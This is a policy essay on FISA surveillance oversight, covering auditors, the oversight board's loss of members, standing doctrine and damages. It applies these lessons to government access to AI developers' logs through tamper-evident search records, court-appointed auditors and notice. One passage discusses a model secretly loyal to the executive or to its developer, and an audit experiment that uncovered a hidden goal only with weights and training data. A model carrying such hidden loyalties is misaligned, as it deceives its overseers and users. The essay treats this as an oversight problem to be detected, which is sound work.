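Rules on searching and sharing logs work only if somebody notices when officials break them. FISA has many checks after surveillance is approved, and some have caught serious violations. But nearly all of them depend on the executive branch, which either conducts them or controls the information they rely on. Unlike a wiretap target, a developer can keep its own record of what the government did with its logs.

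### Who checks FISA surveillance

| Check | What it covers | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| FBI auditors and Justice Department lawyers | Records of FBI searches, and the files behind applications | Report violations to the FISA Court and Congress; start discipline |
| Intelligence director's office | Agencies' targeting and searches, mostly in samples | Publish assessments and yearly statistics |
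| FISA Court | Applications, and violations that the government reports | Demand explanations, require new procedures, refuse approval |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's files and staff | Publish findings and recommendations |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records and briefings from several agencies | Publish findings and advice |
| Congressional committees | Classified rulings and reports, and some court hearings | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, change the law |
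| Lawsuits by people under surveillance | Usually nothing, because the people don't know | Damages or an order to stop |

FBI searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans are the most closely checked. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the oversight board's staff, describes three reviews of each search. The agent needs approval beforehand. Afterwards, a team of seven FBI auditors examines the record of the search, and Justice Department lawyers examine it separately. Before 2023, the lawyers checked only samples and audited some small field offices once every four years.

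An FBI agent who makes a careless search loses access to the data until they retrain, and repeated mistakes within two years can lead to reassignment. If the FBI suspects deliberate or reckless misuse, it suspends the agent's access at once. Compliance also affects field office leaders' bonuses. These penalties probably help, but some FBI staff told the Justice Department's Inspector General that colleagues had become afraid to make legitimate searches. An AI regulator's investigators might react the same way. Punishing unrecorded searches much more severely than honest mistakes would reduce that fear.

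According to the official leaflet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), the Justice Department reports every violation it finds to the FISA Court and Congress, and the FBI's compliance rate is 98.9%. That rate covers only searches that the FBI itself identified as searches for Americans, so it omits any that the FBI failed to record.

The yearly statistics have a similar weakness. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports an increase from 5,518 searches to 7,413. PCLOB found that searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 to 839. Part of the overall increase may come from better counting, because in 2025 the FBI began counting searches made with its filtering tool.

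In 2024 Congress gave twelve of its senior members, including the party leaders and the heads of the intelligence and judiciary committees, the right to attend any FISA Court proceeding or send up to two staff. The Attorney General wrote the rules for these visits, which bar observers from taking notes, limit how they can discuss the hearing with colleagues, and require them to leave when "protected information" comes up. Members can decline to accept the rules, but their staff cannot. In November 2025 the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee complained to the Attorney General about the restrictions. A court for developers' logs should write its own rules for congressional observers, because the department they are observing has an interest in how much they learn.

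### Who discovered the major violations

One way to judge these checks is to ask who brought the worst problems to light, and how long it took.

| Problem | Who brought it to light | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Warrantless collection of messages between Americans and suspected terrorists abroad, from 2001 | Journalists | About 4 years |
| Bulk collection of phone records under Section 215, from 2006 | An NSA contractor and journalists | 7 years |
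| NSA comparison of incoming phone records with unapproved numbers, from 2006 | Justice Department lawyers | More than 2 years |
| Errors in the Carter Page applications, from 2016 | The Justice Department's Inspector General | About 3 years |
| Uncounted FBI searches with a filtering tool, in use since 2014 | Justice Department lawyers | About 10 years, or 6 from when Congress required records of such searches |

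Government lawyers and the Inspector General found cases in which staff had broken the executive's own rules or misled its lawyers. Journalists, rather than these officials, exposed the two programmes that the executive's leaders had approved, in one case with a leak. Goitein (2026) describes the warrantless collection that began in 2001 as a clear violation of FISA. A few congressional leaders and the FISA Court's presiding judge had learned of it in secret, but they could not discuss it publicly and did not stop it.

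The filtering tool is the most useful case for anyone designing a record of searches, because the FBI's system did not record uses of the tool as searches. A Justice Department team noticed this during a field office visit, but the department took about six months, until February 2025, to decide that using the tool counted as a search. The FBI then rebuilt the tool to record each use.

PCLOB thinks the privacy risk was probably minimal, because the filter almost always showed messages that the agent's first search had already found. This is a fair point about how much data the agent could reach, but the record-keeping rule was meant to cover singling out an American from a foreigner's messages. The Justice Department thought that most of these searches, "but not necessarily all", would have met the standard. Nobody can check this estimate, because the FBI has no record of how often agents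 used the tool.

Oversight by Congress has the same limit, because a committee cannot learn in real time about searches that the agency does not record. This weakens a claim by Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. Demand Progress' *Intelligence Court Finds Failures to Follow FISA Rules* (2026), a critical statement from an advocacy group, quotes Himes as saying that he "would know it pretty much in real time" if President Trump abused Section 702.

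The press and the courts sometimes fill these gaps. The public knows about the FISA Court's unpublished ruling of March 2026 only because *The New York Times* reported on it in April, as The American Prospect (2026) points out. Outsiders can also sue for documents, as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, did to get records of FBI violations while Congress was debating Section 702. According to Cato, the FBI finished reviewing the material five days after a judge's order but held it back for more than two weeks after that, and withheld 14 pages completely.

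### Why the people affected rarely get into court

A person who believes the government is unlawfully reading their messages could ask a judge to stop it, but they would need standing, which means showing that the government's conduct has harmed them or is about to. The Supreme Court made this very difficult in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013).

The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who regularly spoke to people abroad whom the government might want to watch. They challenged Section 702 on the day it became law in 2008. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4 because future harm has to be "certainly impending". The majority thought the plaintiffs' fear depended on a series of guesses: that the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 rather than another power, get the FISA Court's approval, succeed in collecting messages, and include the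 plaintiffs' own messages in what it collected.

Some of the plaintiffs had flown abroad to talk to contacts in person because they no longer trusted the phone. The majority held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. The dissenters thought the surveillance was very likely, given whom the plaintiffs spoke to and what the government wanted to know. Their view seems more realistic, but under the majority's rule a programme's secrecy also protects it from challenge.

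The majority answered that the surveillance would still face review, partly because the government must notify defendants before using the evidence against them. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been telling defendants when evidence came from Section 702. They changed this practice only in late 2013, so Hasbajrami learned of the surveillance after he was already in prison. His case later cast doubt on warrantless searches of stored messages. The ACLU could challenge the phone records programme in 2013 because the leaked order named its phone company.

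Proof of surveillance may not be enough for a lawsuit to proceed either. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, offered technical evidence that the NSA was copying some of its internet traffic. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted that this evidence might establish standing but dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

FISA makes unlawful surveillance a crime and lets victims sue for damages. Officials have a defence to prosecution if they followed a court order, which makes sense for an agent who trusted a mistaken judge. The damages remedy has proved weak. Officials accidentally sent a classified document to lawyers for Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity, which learned from it that the government had probably listened to its calls. A trial judge awarded two of those lawyers $20,400 each. In 2012 an appeals court cancelled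 the awards because FISA's damages section does not let anyone sue the government itself. The lawyers could in principle have sued individual officials, but they would have had to prove who was personally responsible for a secret programme.

### The oversight board after January 2025

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was meant to examine what the public cannot see, and its five seats come with access to classified files. On 21 January 2025 a White House personnel official asked two of its three Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days. They refused and the President dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The third Democrat also lost her seat. That left the board with one member, the Republican Beth Williams, when it needs three for a quorum.

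In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had criticised the NSA in 2009 while serving on the FISA Court, ruled the dismissals unlawful. He wrote that an unlimited power to fire members would leave them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his ruling that summer. It thought the government would probably win, because the President can normally dismiss senior officials at will and the board's statute does not clearly prevent it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

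LeBlanc and Felten's position became harder to defend in June 2026. The Supreme Court held in *Slaughter* that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. LeBlanc and Felten might still argue that their board is different because it only investigates and advises. In November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the appeals court to side with them.

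#### The 2026 staff report

The board's staff published their report on 2 April 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire. It found that the 2024 reforms appeared to be working. In the first months after Congress passed them, 98.5% of FBI searches for Americans followed the rules. The NSA and the FBI complied with the rules on choosing foreign targets more than 99.8% of the time. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing contained information from Section 702. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy called the conclusions a strong case for renewal.

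Critics objected more to the report's author, the board's only remaining member, than to its figures. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called it "a BethCLOB report" in comments to Nextgov/FCW (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). Senator Wyden pointed out that the member had served in Trump's first administration. A board spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. The full board also approved the project that December, but it never voted on the finished report.

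The compliance figures are probably accurate for the searches auditors reviewed, since the FISA Court and the Inspector General also found improvement. But the Inspector General's more cautious review covered only about a year of searches, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

The loss of members matters more for the board's advice. In the board's 2023 report, the three Democrats recommended that searches for Americans require the FISA Court's approval, and Williams and another Republican dissented. In 2026 nobody was left on the board to make the Democrats' argument, and the staff warned instead that the FBI might be searching too little.

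The staff report treated the filtering problem as something the FBI had fixed in 2025. A week later, the press reported on the FISA Court's March ruling. Based on those press reports, the Brennan Center argues that the FBI had simply moved to a similar tool, so the 2025 search counts are also incomplete. Readers of the staff report would not have known about this dispute, which outsiders cannot settle while the ruling is secret.

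### When the executive is the one to check

Inspectors general are also part of the executive, and presidents can dismiss them. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) recounts how the administration fired inspectors general at several agencies in early 2025. The FISA Court and Congress are independent of the President, but they learn about most violations from the Justice Department. This arrangement can work when the department wants to catch the officials who broke the rules, but it works much less well if the violation helps the people in charge.

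The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* applies this concern to AI. The executive has good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign government, but no such reason to look for one that favours the executive itself. Every official body now able to evaluate advanced models is part of the executive.

The article argues that an administration might not need to order such a model, because developers depend on the executive for export licences, security approvals and contracts. It does not claim that any administration has ordered one. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. A company in that position may guess what officials want and train its model accordingly. Officials who have access to test a model also have a chance to influence how it behaves.

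The executive branch has some incentive to police itself. An agency may want to expose a rival, career staff may object, and an administration that expects to lose an election has reason to fear a model loyal to whoever holds office. The Justice Department's Inspector General, for example, issued a report on Carter Page that embarrassed the FBI, which is part of the same department. But these motives are unreliable, particularly after *Slaughter*.

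If the model in Situation D were secretly loyal to the President instead of the company's leaders, the judge on a FISA-type court would never hear about the case. Such a court acts only when the government applies to it, and the officials who would have to apply work for the President. Even an excellent standard of proof and a skilled amicus would therefore make no difference.

The article proposes an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, or in a similarly protected body. The evaluator would need to do more than question the model. In an experiment the article describes, auditors looked for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. They found it only when they had the model's weights and training data, and a team that could only question the model failed.

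GAO can already subpoena private records that a law entitles it to see, so Congress could give it a right to see developers' training records and let it ask a judge to authorize surprise inspections. GAO could then investigate and report, but it could not fine anyone, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official it can remove, and Congress can remove the head of GAO. The main result would therefore be a report to Congress, which would help only if members were willing to act on it.

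### A developer's own record of government searches

If a regulator reads a developer's logs in a controlled room, every search has to pass through a computer run by the developer or the court. The developer can therefore know much more about how the government uses its access than a wiretap target or a company that supplies data under Section 702. A wiretap target cannot tell how often agents listen, and a Section 702 company knows which accounts' data it handed over but not what officials search for afterwards.

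The record of searches should be tamper-evident, so that nobody can change it later without others noticing. In one common method, the computer records who made each search, when, under which order, for what reason, and which files it returned. It then calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone later edits an old entry, its hash and all the hashes after it no longer match. The computer sends the latest hash to the judge, the regulator and the developer every day, so that none of them can replace the whole record unnoticed.

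To avoid the weakness in the FBI's system, such a record should also list every file an official opened, including those reached by filtering an earlier result. If the official used an AI model to read the logs, the record should include the official's instructions and everything the model read.

A developer can learn a great deal about the inquiry from a complete record. This hardly matters in Situation A, but in Situations B and D the people under suspicion could use the record to work out what the investigators know. In those two situations, the court's staff should run the computer and keep the entries. The developer would get only the daily fingerprints, which don't reveal the entries as long as the computer adds random characters to each entry to prevent guessing. When the secrecy ended, the developer would receive the entries and could check them against the fingerprints.

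The method cannot show what officials do with a copy on a machine that only they control. It also proves only that an entry has not changed, so an official could still enter a false reason. To catch either problem, someone has to compare the record with the judge's order and with any logs that turn up outside the room. A developer would have a strong interest in doing this to protect its trade secrets, but less interest in checking whether officials read a user's chats or an engineer's messages, so an independent auditor should check those entries.

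### Auditors of the developer and of the government

The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on private auditors, but they would examine only the developer. An IVO, the licensed auditor that a very large developer must hire, could report that the developer had hidden its test records, but would have no duty to ask what the Commerce Department or the Attorney General did with records they obtained from the developer.

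IVOs would be poorly placed to take on that job. An IVO that criticised Commerce would be criticising the department whose Under Secretary could revoke its licence. The developer would also be paying its fees. The U.S. House bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, and GAO would report every year on whether they are, but the bill has no equivalent test of their independence from the government.

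The bill also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a disaster caused by a model it assessed, unless its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Few firms would accept the work if one missed warning could bankrupt them, so some protection is reasonable. But this protection leaves the loss of a licence, which the executive would impose, as the main penalty for careless auditing.

Auditors of government access should therefore answer to somebody else. The court could appoint them for fixed terms and pay them. They could review every search that named a person or reached user chats, along with a random sample of the rest. Justice Department lawyers already review every recorded FBI search for an American, so this much review seems manageable for an agency that investigates a few incidents a year. The auditors should send their findings to the judge, Congress and the regulator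 at the same time, as IVOs would send theirs to Commerce and the developer.

### Reports to Congress and the states

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to report to Congress and the President every year from January 2028, with anonymous, combined information about the safety incidents that developers had reported. The report would not have to include how often officials demanded an auditor's supporting materials, how many people's messages those materials contained, or whether anyone misused them. The bill therefore requires less reporting on government access than FISA, whose yearly statistics at least count orders, targets and recorded searches.

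A lawsuit like Cato's would not help much either, because the bill exempts assessment reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act. An exemption for trade secrets makes sense, but Congress should not extend it to records of the government's own conduct, such as a list of improper searches with the company's information removed.

The committees should get the full figures for each company. The public version could combine companies or use ranges so that no single company can be identified. Both versions should include searches that broke the rules, corrections the regulator made to its applications, and notices it sent late.

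State attorneys general who opt in to the bill's scheme could provide a check outside the federal government. But a state cannot start a suit while the federal Attorney General is suing the developer over the same violation, and a later federal suit pauses the state's case. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore file a weak case to delay the states. Letting a judge decide whether the federal case was serious enough to justify the delay would reduce this risk.

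### Notice and damages

The FRONTIER Act's sections on reporting and auditing do not require anyone to tell users or staff that officials have read their messages. They also provide no damages if officials misuse those messages. Without notice, even a right to damages would be of little use after *Clapper* to somebody who cannot show that a search took place.

Notice should go to anyone whose chats an official opened and to any employee whom an official searched for by name. People whose chats only passed through an automatic filter would not need notice. The developer should send the notices to users because it knows which account each chat came from. The regulator often should not know this, and would have to identify anonymous users just to notify them. The notice should go out within perhaps 30 days of the search, or when the judge ends the secrecy, and should give the date, the type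 of record and the order that allowed the search.

A person who receives notice might still lack standing to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot let people sue over a broken rule that did them no real harm. Unlawfully reading someone's private conversation should count as real harm, since courts have long treated such intrusions as a wrong. A missing entry in the search record probably would not count by itself, so the developer or the court's auditor would need to raise that kind of violation with the judge who signed the order.

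Congress can avoid the problem in the Al-Haramain case by making the government liable. A separate statute already lets people sue the United States for wilfully misusing information from FISA surveillance or stored communications, with a minimum award of $10,000. A similar provision for developers' logs should also cover careless misuse, because most of the agents in the Page case apparently did not intend to mislead anyone. The minimum could be lower for a careless search that affected many people. At $10,000 each, one badly written search that opened 5,000 users' chats would cost the government $50 million, and that risk might lead a regulator to avoid searches it ought to make.

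Developers should be able to recover their losses as well, for example if an official gave a training method to a competitor. Money is a poor remedy once a secret has spread, so a developer that finds an unauthorised search in its record should be able to go straight to the judge. The judge could then suspend the regulator's access to the logs that day, while the court's sealed copy preserved the evidence.
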